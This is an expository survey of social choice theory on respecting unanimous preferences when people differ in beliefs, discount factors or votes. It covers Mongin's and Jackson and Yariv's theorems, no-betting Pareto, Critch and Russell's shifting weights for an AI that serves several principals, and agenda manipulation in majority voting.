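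A planner who respected every unanimous preference would have to ignore the −4.4s and add 0.4 to 0.4. This sum gives the first man's utility a weight of 0.9 and his opponent's a weight of 0.1 if the first man wins, and reverses the weights if the second man wins. A planner with one set of beliefs and one utility function can't reproduce this pattern, because the relative importance of the two men would have to stay the same whoever won. The difficulty goes away if the men share their beliefs or if the planner gives one of them zero weight.

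In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser generalised the point. They considered a group that maximises expected utility, with probabilities that depend only on its members' probabilities and utilities that depend only on its members' utilities. They proved that if the group adopts any probabilities its members all share, and its choices are always Pareto efficient, then it must copy the probabilities of a single member.

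Mongin's 1995 theorem assumes that each person, and an observer who combines their preferences, satisfies the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, so that each acts as if maximising expected utility with their own probabilities. It also assumes that the observer respects unanimous preferences, as the Pareto principle requires. Technical conditions ensure that people's probabilities and utilities differ enough. The theorem does not assume that the group combines beliefs and values separately. Under the weak Pareto principle, the observer must copy either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under the strong principle, no such observer can exist. Mongin reports that most writers would resolve the conflict by keeping Savage's axioms and dropping the Pareto principle.

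Spurious agreements are easy to construct. Suppose Ana prefers roses to beans, Ben prefers beans to roses, and their probabilities differ at all. Savage's framework allows arbitrarily fine divisions of events, so there is some event that Ana thinks is more likely than not and Ben thinks is less likely than not. Both then prefer "roses if it happens, beans if it doesn't" to the reverse.

### Is a spurious agreement a reason for anything?

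Mongin also has an argument against respecting such agreements that does not rely on the impossibility theorem. It has three premises:

1. An observer who ranks one option above another needs a reason.
2. The fact that people prefer an option is not a reason in itself.
3. The observer may draw only on people's preferences and on their reasons for having them.

The observer therefore has to rely on people's reasons. When those reasons contradict each other, the observer needs a principle for deciding between them, and premise 3 doesn't supply one. So the observer doesn't have to follow the agreement, but doesn't have to choose the opposite either.

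Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a neighbour that is modernising quickly. Some people in the poor country hope and expect that the bridge will end the old way of life. The others want the old ways to last and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to fund it.

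A critic will probably deny premise 2. Mongin defends it by observing that tastes alone carry little moral force and that people often prefer what is bad for them, as smokers do. But when a decision affects only the people who agree on it, their wish is normally a good reason to let them have their way. A planner who stops the duel overrides the men's judgement about their own lives, which is paternalistic. Mongin partly answers this objection by distinguishing the Pareto principle, which concerns what is better, from democratic sovereignty, under which a decision is legitimate because the people made it. An outsider can therefore accept the citizens' right to build the bridge without taking their agreement as evidence that it is a good idea. This distinction is less useful to someone who has to choose on the citizens' behalf.

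The argument also seems to prove too much. Mongin applies it to a version of the bridge example without uncertainty, in which everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but each thinks the bridge worthwhile overall. Mongin holds that their agreement still doesn't bind anyone. By that standard, if Ana put up with the vegetables in a garden plan for the sake of the roses and Ben did the opposite, their agreement on the plan wouldn't bind their landlord. Yet neither has made a mistake, and many ordinary compromises work this way.

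A narrower argument is that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be mistaken. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares two trades. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In the other, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. Each stakes a dollar, and Ann takes both dollars if the price is above $100. The equations for the two trades are identical, so a rule based only on preferences must treat them the same way, even though Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil.

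This argument also answers the charge of paternalism better, because the planner doesn't have to decide whose belief is wrong. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, compare the planner to a mother whose two children want to trade. She may not know which child is mistaken, but she can ask them for one consistent story in which both gain. They think the case for restricting bets is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. The charge of paternalism has little force there because, unlike people who agree to a duel, the members whose savings are at risk did not choose to take the risk.

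### Which agreements should bind a planner?

Several authors have proposed weaker versions of the Pareto principle that respect some agreements under uncertainty and not others.

Gilboa and colleagues limit the principle to options whose outcomes have the same probabilities according to everyone. If all are indifferent between two such options, the planner must be too. They prove that a planner meets this condition exactly when the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utilities and the planner's probabilities are a weighted combination of theirs, with weights adding up to 1. Further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights. Surprisingly, the condition restricts the planner's beliefs even about matters on which people disagree. The proof starts with an event that everyone gives a probability of one half. Suppose the planner gives it a higher probability and prefers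 some outcome x to another outcome y. Everyone is indifferent between "x if it happens, y if not" and "y if it happens, x if not", but the planner prefers the first, which violates the condition. The rest of the proof extends this result to all probabilities.

Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, object that people can agree on a probability and all be wrong, because each lacks information that another has. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same utilities, and exactly one of three events will happen. Both start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Option f gives each of them 1 if the first or third event happens, and option g gives each of them 1 if the second does. Ana then learns privately that the third event won't happen, and Ben learns privately that the first won't. Each now gives the second event a probability of about 0.04 and prefers f, but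 their combined information shows that the second event will happen, so g is better for both.

They agree about values and about the probabilities that matter, so the condition requires the planner to choose f. But someone who knew what both had learned would be certain of the second event and choose g. Averaging 0.04 and 0.04 can't lead to that choice. In a similar example with balls drawn from an urn, Mongin shows that the problem disappears if each person hears the other's conclusion and works out what the other must have seen. He suspects that more complicated cases need several rounds of this exchange.

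*No-betting Pareto*, the condition in the 2013 paper by Gilboa and colleagues, covers more agreements. Under it, a change counts as an improvement if everyone affected prefers it and there is at least one belief that, if they all held it, would lead each of them to expect to be better off. Nobody has to actually hold that belief. The duel fails because no shared belief would lead both men to expect a gain.

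When people disagree about probabilities, there can still be a shared belief that would justify their agreement to share a risk. Agnes needs $1 million for a company that will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but isn't willing to risk her own money. Barry, an investor who puts the chance at 30%, offers the million in return for half the profit. He gains in expectation if the chance is above about 18%, and she gains if it is above zero, so any shared estimate above about 18% would justify the deal.

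The condition is equivalent to requiring that, for every way of weighting the people involved, the weighted total of their utilities is higher with the change than without it in at least one possible state of the world. The duel fails this test with equal weights, because the total is −4 whoever wins and 0 if nobody fights. A regulator can therefore apply the condition without knowing what anyone believes, but it still has to know or stipulate their utilities.

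One weakness is that the shared belief can be far-fetched. Suppose the duel has a third possible result, in which both men miss, become friends and get a utility of 1 each. Both men think this is impossible, but if they shared a belief that it was certain, both would gain, so the condition now supports the duel. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that the possible states must be chosen carefully. They still prefer not to restrict the shared belief to the range that people actually hold, because when beliefs conflict, at least one person is wrong and everyone may be.

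Gayer and colleagues found another weakness. Changes that each satisfy the condition can add up to one that does not. Suppose Ana is certain that it will rain and Ben is certain that it won't.

| Option | Ana, if rain | Ana, if dry | Ben, if rain | Ben, if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h | 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| f | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

Ana and Ben both prefer f to h and h to g. A shared probability of rain between 1/3 and 2/5 justifies the move from g to h, and one between 3/5 and 2/3 justifies the move from h to f. But Ana gains from moving directly from g to f only if rain is more likely than not, and Ben only if it is less likely than not, so no shared probability justifies that move. Gayer and colleagues prove that a series of such moves cannot lead to a pure bet if people start without any risk and each move only redistributes a fixed amount of wealth.

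They also propose a stricter condition, *unanimity Pareto*, which endorses a change only if everyone gains according to each person's actual beliefs. Agnes and Barry's deal passes, since both their probabilities are above 18%. The condition fails to endorse a deal in which Ada offers to work 16 hours a day for three years on a company that she thinks has a 90% chance of success, while her investor, Babbage, thinks the chance is 30%. By his estimate, investing is worthwhile for him, but the work isn't worthwhile for her. Refusing to endorse this deal seems too cautious to us, because Babbage isn't exploiting Ada's optimism any more than most investors exploit the optimism of founders.

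Billot and Qu (2020), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, propose a similar condition, *belief-proof Pareto*, for a planner who can rank every pair of options. It restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. A later paper by Kurata and Nakamura describes the agreements this condition respects as those that would survive an exchange of beliefs. Billot and Qu prove that the condition is equivalent to averaging people's beliefs and averaging their utilities separately. The table for the duel shows why averaging is compatible with such agreements, since if every cell is positive, so is any average of the cells. But averaging can still go wrong when people hold different private information.

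Mongin and Pivato avoid averaging. They divide uncertainty in advance into an objective source, such as a coin toss, and a subjective one, about which people may hold different beliefs. They describe two compromises. In one, the planner keeps the full Pareto principle and adds up people's expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. This planner assigns probabilities to the coin toss but not to the subjective source, and permits the duel, so Mongin and Pivato reject this compromise.

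In the compromise they prefer, the planner has probabilities for both the objective and the subjective source of uncertainty, and respects unanimity about final outcomes and about options on which only the objective uncertainty remains. The planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the planner's beliefs about the subjective source need not be related to theirs. In the example with three events, a planner who knew what Ana and Ben had learned could therefore choose g. The drawback is that the condition doesn't require the planner to have good judgement, so a planner with no special information can also give a probability of 0.1 to an event that everyone else puts at 0.9, and overrule people who agree about both facts and values.

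The table shows whether each condition requires the planner to respect the agreement in the three examples.

| Condition | When an agreement counts | Duel | Agnes and Barry | Ada and Babbage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pareto principle | Always | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No-betting Pareto | Some shared belief would make everyone gain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity Pareto and belief-proof Pareto | Everyone gains by each person's beliefs | No | Yes | No |
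| Agreed probabilities | Everyone gives the outcomes the same probabilities | No | No | No |
| Mongin and Pivato's preferred compromise | Only objective uncertainty remains | No | No | No |

A "no" does not always forbid the option. A planner who averages beliefs would probably approve Agnes and Barry's deal, but based on the planner's own calculation rather than their agreement. The 2013 paper by Gilboa and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of decision. A country deciding whether to build nuclear power plants needs a complete ranking, which averaging provides. Trades between individuals don't need one, and no-betting Pareto seems the best choice for them because it rejects only trades that no consistent belief could support.

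### People with a range of beliefs

Many people can't give a precise probability. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, represent each person's beliefs by a set of probabilities. A person judges one option at least as good as another only if it has at least as high an expected utility under every probability in the set, and otherwise withholds judgement. (Their 2026 paper, described in the previous section, treats people who are unsure of their tastes.)

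They ask what happens if the planner must also avoid judging option X at least as good as option Y when no individual does. When everyone has precise beliefs, this condition is almost the same as the ordinary Pareto principle.

Suppose two politicians are considering a reform. The status quo gives both a utility of 0. In one state of the world the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both think the probability of the first state is between 0.2 and 0.8. Ann can't rule out 0.8, at which the reform gives her an expected utility of 10, and Bob can't rule out 0.2, at which it gives him the same. So neither judges the status quo at least as good as the reform, and the planner must not either. But the reform's total utility is −40 in both states, so anyone who gives the two politicians equal weight must prefer the status quo.

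This is the duel again, except that Ann and Bob have the same set of probabilities, and each reaches the shared conclusion by relying on a different one. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if people's tastes are varied enough, the planner's utility function can give positive weight to more than one person only if those people all hold the same single probability, so a person with imprecise beliefs who gets any weight gets all of it. By contrast, under an earlier theorem by Danan and colleagues, which uses only the ordinary Pareto principle, the planner can give everyone some weight as long as at least one probability is plausible to them all.

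Kurata and Nakamura propose applying the condition only when people's tastes about the possible results don't conflict. The planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities. Whichever probability we pick from each person's set, the planner's set must also contain some weighted average of those picked.

Suppose the reform now gives Ann and Bob 30 each in the first state and −70 each in the second, so they gain in expectation only if the first state's probability is above 0.7. Ann puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither judges the reform at least as good as the status quo. The corresponding rule from Danan and colleagues would let the planner adopt Ann's most optimistic figure, 0.8, and approve the reform. Kurata and Nakamura's condition rules this out because it requires the planner to consider some probability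 between Bob's 0.3 and Ann's 0.6 plausible, and the reform has an expected loss at any such probability.

The condition has two drawbacks. If everyone withholds judgement between two options, the planner must too, so a planner who always has to choose cannot satisfy it. It also gives the wrong answer in Mongin and Pivato's example. Ana and Ben share their tastes, and neither judges g at least as good as f, so the condition forbids the planner from judging it so, although g is better.

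### An AI whose principals have different models of the world

Suppose an AI system acts over a long period for several *principals*, the people whose interests it serves, and each has her own utility function and her own model of how the world works. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when each principal judges the system's policy by her own model, a Pareto efficient policy must give more influence over time to those whose models predicted the system's observations better, rather than keep their weights fixed.

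The reasoning has three steps:

1. If the system can randomise between policies, every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated with that principal's model.
2. A principal's expected utility is a sum over possible histories of observations. Each term is the probability that her model gives to the history, multiplied by the utility she expects after it.
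3. The system's actions after a particular history affect only the terms for that history. From then on, it therefore acts as if each principal's weight were her original weight multiplied by the probability that her model gave to what the system has observed.

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and the system observes something to which Ana's model gave a probability of 0.9 and Ben's gave 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule for comparing two models, but here the weights determine how much each person's interests count as well as how much the system trusts their forecasts. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and examined its behaviour in a small environment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential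 Decision-Making*.

An example shows why both principals would want this at the start. The system will divide a budget between Ana and Ben after seeing whether it rains. Ana's model gives rain a probability of 0.9, and Ben's gives it 0.3. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their share, so the best division gives each person a share equal to their weight.

| Weather | Ana's share | Ben's share |
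|---|---|---|
| Rain | 75% | 25% |
| Dry | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Ana expects as much utility under her own model as she would get from a guaranteed 63% of the budget, and Ben expects as much under his as he would get from a guaranteed 60%. Both prefer this arrangement to a fixed equal split, so a system that always divided the budget equally would overrule them both.

The two guarantees add up to more than the whole budget, which suggests that the arrangement is a bet. For any shared probability of rain, at least one of the principals would do better with the equal split, so no-betting Pareto does not support the shifting weights. A system could instead average the two principals' models and keep equal weights, but both principals would expect to do better with the shifting weights.

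### Would the principals accept the shift later?

Once it has rained, Ben gets 25% and would prefer the equal split. Ana wouldn't, so keeping to the policy doesn't overrule a unanimous preference. The same is true after any history that had positive probability under both models. The rest of the policy maximises a positively weighted sum of the principals' updated expectations, so no change would be better for both. But a principal who is losing will want to renegotiate, and the arrangement will last only if she cannot withdraw.

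The case for holding Ben to the agreement is that he made a bet and lost. The system used his own forecast, and he would have received 87.5% if it had stayed dry. This argument is persuasive for a single budget, but less so for a system that makes many kinds of decisions, because the new weights apply to all of them. For example, a bad forecast about rain would also reduce Ben's say over the garden.

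The shift also compounds, so ten observations like the first would put the weights at 59,049 to 1. Even a small difference between the models has a large effect in the long run. If an event happens 60% of the time, and Ana's model says 60% while Ben's says 50%, the weights will typically be more than 20,000 to 1 in Ana's favour after 500 independent observations. And if Ben's model gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, his weight falls to zero and never recovers. Few people would knowingly stake all their future influence on their model of the world, especially when signing on behalf of others, as a government does with a treaty.

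Principals also have an incentive to misreport their models. If Ben reports honestly and Ana reports a 77% chance of rain instead of 90%, she still gets 72% of the budget if it rains, and her share if it stays dry rises from 12.5% to about 25%. By her true model, this is worth as much to her as a guaranteed 65% of the budget, compared with 63% if she reports honestly. A designer who wants the efficient policy therefore needs a way to find out what the principals really believe.

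Some of these disagreements may come from differences in information. If Ana has seen a weather report and Ben hasn't, the designer can show it to him before they settle the terms. If their models then give the same probabilities, the weights won't change. If Ana and Ben still disagree after seeing the same evidence, the designer could set a minimum weight for each of them. Both might then expect less than they would from the unrestricted policy, but neither could lose all influence over the system.

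## Rewards spread over time

People who agree about every probability may still disagree about how much a delay matters. Economists and designers of learning agents usually describe the effect of delay with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each period of delay. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9. A reward of 100 two periods from now is worth 25 to Ana and 81 to Ben.

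A planner who serves both might use a discount factor of 0.7, midway between theirs. A proposed change would add 48 to each one's reward now, subtract 140 next period and add 100 the period after.

| Whose valuation | Weight now | Weight next period | Weight after that | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +3 |
| Ben (0.9) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | +3 |
| Planner using 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | −1 |
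| Average of Ana's and Ben's valuations | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 | +3 |

Ana and Ben both want the change, and the planner rejects it.

### Why a compromise discount factor fails

The change is worth 48 − 140d + 100d² to someone with discount factor d. This equals 100(d − 0.6)(d − 0.8), which is negative only when d is between 0.6 and 0.8. Ana discounts the loss of 140 so heavily that the immediate 48 outweighs it. Ben gives the loss more weight, but he also counts most of the final 100. Someone with a discount factor between 0.6 and 0.8 gives the loss substantial weight but discounts the final 100 too much for the gains to make up for it.

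The same trick works against any compromise. For a planner who uses 0.6, for example, a change whose value is proportional to (d − 0.55)(d − 0.65) pleases Ana and Ben and displeases the planner. A factor outside their range fails even sooner. A planner who uses 0.95 would give up 92 now for 100 next period, which neither Ana nor Ben would do. Only 0.5 and 0.9 themselves are safe. (If there are only two periods, the average factor is safe too, because the value of a change is then a straight line in d, and a line that is positive at both ends is positive in the middle.)

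Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove a general version for groups whose members all receive the same stream of rewards. Their planner ranks streams with a smooth function, respects unanimous preferences, and meets a condition they call time consistency. Under this condition, the ranking of two streams must not change when the same reward is placed before both, or when a reward they share in some period is replaced by another in both. Koopmans (1960) showed that a continuous function can meet this condition only if it is a discounted sum with a single discount factor. Jackson and Yariv show that this factor must belong to some member of the group. If no two members share a discount factor, the planner must adopt that member's preferences and ignore everyone else's. In the version published in 2015, they summarize the result by saying that if discount factors differ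 at all, every method that is Pareto efficient and not dictatorial is time-inconsistent.

### Averaging the valuations

Averaging what the change is worth to Ana and to Ben, as in the last row of the table, avoids the violation. The average is a weighted sum of their utilities with positive weights, so it can't overrule a preference they share.

But no single discount factor produces the weights 1, 0.7 and 0.53, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. The planner discounts by 0.7 between now and next period, by about 0.76 over the following period and by about 0.81 over the one after. The factor approaches Ben's 0.9 because Ana's weight on distant rewards shrinks faster than his. If a large population had discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, each member would be consistent over time, but the average weight on a reward t periods away would be 1/(1 + t). Psychologists use this "hyperbolic" discounting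 to describe impulsive people.

Such a planner is less patient when a choice involves the present than when it involves only future periods, a pattern known as *present bias*. Suppose the planner can have 110 next period or 150 the period after. Today the planner values these at 77 and 79.5, and so plans to wait for the 150. When next period arrives, the values are 110 and 105, and the planner takes the 110.

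People who play the planner's part behave in much this way. In the experiments in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), subjects chose reward streams for other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed present bias, and under 2% were time-consistent. The experimenters induced the discount factors by paying recipients different exchange rates for tokens of different colours, so nobody had to wait. The subjects' own impatience therefore can't explain the result, which concerns how people combine other people's valuations.

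### A planner who revises can make everyone worse off

Ana and Ben disagree about whether to take the 110, so the revision alone does not overrule a preference they share. Two decisions in a row can overrule a shared preference.

Suppose the planner averages their valuations anew each period, always with equal weights. In period 0, the planner can give up 69 to gain 100 in period 1. The average value of this trade is 70 − 69 = 1, so the planner accepts. In period 1, the planner will be offered 110 immediately in exchange for giving up 150 in period 2. Valued from period 0, this second trade is a loss of 2.5, so the planner intends to refuse it. Valued from period 1, it is a gain of 5, so the planner accepts it.

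The two decisions together change the rewards by −69, +210 and −150. Judged from period 0, this change is worth −69 + 105 − 37.5 = −1.5 to Ana and −69 + 189 − 121.5 = −1.5 to Ben, so both would have preferred the planner to refuse both offers. The first offer lowers the value to Ana by 19 and raises the value to Ben by 21. The second lowers Ben's by more than 21 and raises Ana's by less than 19. Foreseeing the second offer doesn't help the planner, because it will accept that offer whether or not it accepted the first. To avoid this outcome, the planner needs some way to commit in advance, or different weights in period 1.

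### Weights that shrink at each person's own rate

The planner gets weights that work by multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor after every period. In period 1, Ana's weight is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9. The second offer is worth 35 to Ana and −25 to Ben, so the weighted total is 17.5 − 22.5 = −5, and the planner refuses it, as originally planned.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, use this rule to dispute what Jackson and Yariv's theorem rules out. They separate three properties:

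- *Time consistency*: a plan that is best today is still best when the time comes to carry it out.
- *Time invariance*: the planner ranks possible futures in the same way at every date.
- *Stationarity*: putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change today's ranking of them.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. By the theorem, a planner who gives weight to people with different discount factors can't be stationary, so the planner must give up either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv get inconsistency because they assume invariance, a point they mention in a footnote. Millner and Heal prove that a planner who maximises a weighted sum of discounted utilities is time-consistent exactly when the weights shrink as described.

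In *The aggregation of preferences*, Zuber (2011) reached a related result for the case where each person may have a separate stream. A planner who respects the Pareto principle can be both time-consistent and independent of history only if individual utilities are additive and the planner's objective is a weighted sum of them. Stationarity also requires everyone to have the same constant discount rate. Zuber thinks real preferences are unlikely to meet these conditions.

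Anyone who accepts shifting weights has to accept that one person's share can shrink to almost nothing. Suppose a fixed budget arrives each period, nobody can save any of it, and each person's utility is again the logarithm of their share, so that the best shares equal the weights. If the weights start at 5 to 1 in Ana's favour, she gets 83% of the first budget, 46% of the fourth and about 1.4% of the eleventh. Both Ana and Ben prefer this plan to an equal split in every period, so a planner who imposed the equal split would overrule them both. The arithmetic is similar to that for weights that shift with observations, except that here the shift is certain from the start.

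*Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) surveys models of a growing economy where this happens on a larger scale. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that in every efficient allocation, only the most patient person keeps consuming in the long run. Everyone else's consumption falls to or towards zero, even if they are only slightly less patient. Pakhnin concludes that the idea of Pareto optimality "becomes problematic" when people discount differently.

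Whether the outcome is unfair depends on who bears it. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each half. Ada, who is impatient, spends hers quickly, and ten years later she has much less than Bertha. A planner who applied equal weights again at that point would take money from Bertha to give to Ada, even though the gap came only from the twins' own choices. Miyagishima (2023) argues more generally that ignoring the past can be a good rule for an individual but a poor one for judging a society. If one person received 20 last period and the other received nothing, that seems relevant to what each should get now.

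The argument is weaker when different people receive the early and later rewards. If "Ana" is a town, the residents who get 1.4% in the eleventh period may never have received any of the 83%. Millner and Heal acknowledge that time invariance may describe choices between generations better than choices within a fixed group.

### What Pitis proves about reward functions

Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markovian* reward, which depends only on the current state and action. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that objectives with Markovian rewards can't always be combined into another such objective if their discount factors differ.

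The theorem assumes that each component objective and the combined objective satisfy expected utility theory and are time-consistent, that the combined objective is indifferent whenever every component is, and that every component has some influence. These conditions are mild enough to permit a negative weight, which Pitis allows for cases such as a sociopath's preferences.

The proof computes the same difference in two ways and compares the results. Suppose the agent takes some action now and then follows either plan P or plan Q.

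1. Let A and B be the amounts by which P is better than Q for Ana and for Ben, judged next period. Judged today, they are 0.5A and 0.9B.
2. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum with the same weights a and b in every state. The combined difference, judged today, is therefore 0.5aA + 0.9bB.
3. If the combined objective has its own Markovian reward and a discount factor g, the difference judged today is also g(aA + bB).
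4. Choose P and Q so that Ana is indifferent. Then A = 0, and g must be 0.9. Choose them so that Ben is indifferent, and g must be 0.5.

The contradiction remains even if g can depend on the state and the action. A designer who adds Ana's reward to Ben's and trains with any single discount factor therefore misrepresents the preferences of at least one of them.

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on history, again by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. The agent stores one extra number per objective, updates it at each step, and treats these numbers as part of the state. This makes the reward Markovian again without a full record of the past. If the discount factors are constants, the numbers depend only on how much time has passed, so the agent only needs to track time. If the factors vary with the situation, two histories of equal length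 can produce different weights.

Pitis illustrates the failure with an agent that can work or play in each period. Work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5.

| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. If it weighs the two objectives equally again tomorrow, the same table applies and it plays again. Repeating this choice leads to constant play, the worst plan of the four. The play objective ranks this plan first, so the two objectives do not unanimously prefer another. But if the agent at each date counts as a separate component, all of them prefer constant work, which gives each 3.00 instead of 1.00. With the shifting weights, play counts for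 0.5 and work for 0.9 after the first period. Working at once is then worth 2.70, against 2.68 for playing once more, so the agent keeps to its plan.

This gives the first period control over all later ones, which Pitis also finds objectionable, because the present generation "should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors". Under a proposed compromise, *historical discounting*, old commitments fade because at each step the agent keeps a fixed fraction of the accumulated weights and replaces the rest with the weights it would adopt if it were starting now. In the example, a high enough fraction still leads the agent to play once and then work. Pitis leaves open how to set the combined discount factor and warns against accepting a value just because it seems to work.

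### Rewards that never end

The opposite approach is to treat all periods alike. In the work-and-play example, an agent that looks for the best fixed routine, regardless of when it starts, will always choose work. Playing once first would raise the first period's value from 3.00 to 3.20 without lowering the value of any later period, so optimizing the time-neutral objective misses an improvement.

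Long-run average reward, a common objective for tasks with no natural end, has this fault. Treat each period's reward as a component and compare a stream of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on with a stream of zeros. The first stream is better in every period, but its average is about 0.0075 over the first 1,000 periods and tends to zero as the number of periods grows, so the two streams tie. The error is only a false tie, because the average can never rank the zeros strictly higher, but an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily may still choose them. Such an agent would also be indifferent to losing a million units of reward in its first hour.

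A discounted sum ranks the two streams correctly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first is worth about 2.56 and the second is worth nothing. But discounting gives later periods much less weight. At 0.9, all the periods after the first fifty together carry about 0.5% of the total weight.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no formula escapes this choice. No function that assigns a number to every infinite stream can satisfy both of these conditions:

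- *Strong Pareto*: the number rises if some period improves and none gets worse.
- *Equal treatment*: the number stays the same if two periods swap their rewards.

The theorem holds even if every reward is 0 or 1. The proof builds so many streams that their values can't all fit on the number line. We can list the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let S(r) be the stream that pays 1 in period n if the nth fraction in the list is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let T(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to 1. Suppose a function W satisfies both conditions.

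1. T(r) is better than S(r) in one period and worse in none, so W is higher for T(r). There is a gap between the two values.
2. Take a larger number s. S(s) pays 1 wherever S(r) does, and in infinitely many other periods. T(r) has only a single 1 that S(r) lacks. If S(s) pays 0 in that period, swap the 1 with a 0 in a period where S(s) pays 1. Equal treatment keeps W unchanged, and S(s) is now better than the swapped stream in some periods and worse in none. So W is higher for S(s) than for T(r).
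3. The gap for s therefore lies wholly above the gap for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, and no two overlap.
4. Each gap contains a fraction, so each real number would have a fraction of its own. There are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

*On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* (Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2009) shows that replacing strong Pareto with a condition that need not respond to gains in only finitely many periods does not remove the impossibility under equal treatment.

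Other compromises do work, and Basu and Mitra, in *Possibility Theorems for Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams Equitably*, find several objectives that become possible when the Pareto condition is weaker or the possible rewards are restricted. For instance, if every reward is a non-negative whole number, an objective equal to the smallest reward in the stream treats all periods equally and rises whenever every period improves. Without the whole-number restriction, this objective can be undefined, because a stream such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has no smallest reward.

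A designer can also compare running totals instead of assigning each stream a single number, ranking one stream above another if its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This rule satisfies both of Basu and Mitra's conditions and ranks 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on above the zeros, but it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, the running totals of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, while those of 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, so the lead switches every period.

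## Majority votes taken step by step or issue by issue

If everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option will win a majority vote between the two. But groups with more than two options often hold several majority votes in a row, and they can end up with an option that everyone likes less than another available one, even though no single vote goes against a unanimous preference.

### An agenda that elects the wrong plan

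Ana, Ben and a third neighbour, Cara, must choose one of four plans for the garden.

| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | a | b | c | d |
| Ben | b | c | d | a |
| Cara | c | d | a | b |

All three prefer c to d. Their landlord sets an *agenda*, a fixed order of votes. The neighbours vote first between b and c, then between the winner and a, and then between the winner of that vote and d.

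| Vote | Winner | Who votes for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| b against c | b | Ana and Ben |
| b against a | a | Ana and Cara |
| a against d | d | Ben and Cara |

The neighbours get d, although they would all rather have c. They never compared the two, because b eliminated c before d came up.

This can happen only if the majority's preferences run in a cycle. Here a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Without a cycle, and with an odd number of voters who are never indifferent, one plan would beat each of the others. Such a plan, called a *Condorcet winner*, wins under every agenda. It is also efficient, because any plan that everyone preferred to it would beat it. With a cycle, the agenda can decide the result. Only the agenda above, out of twelve possible agendas of this kind, elects d, but a landlord who wanted d and knew the neighbours' preferences could choose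 that agenda.

The failure also requires at least four plans. Anyone who prefers d to another plan also prefers c to that plan, so c beats every plan that d beats. Therefore, if b beats c, b also beats d. For d to win, a fourth plan has to beat b and then lose to d.

*Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013) describes a safer procedure. The group lists the plans in any order and compares the first with all the others. If the first plan beats them all, it wins. Otherwise the group discards it, along with every plan it beat, and repeats with the next remaining plan. A plan that eliminates c also eliminates d, so d can never outlast c. With the list a, b, c, d, the group discards a and b, and then c beats d.

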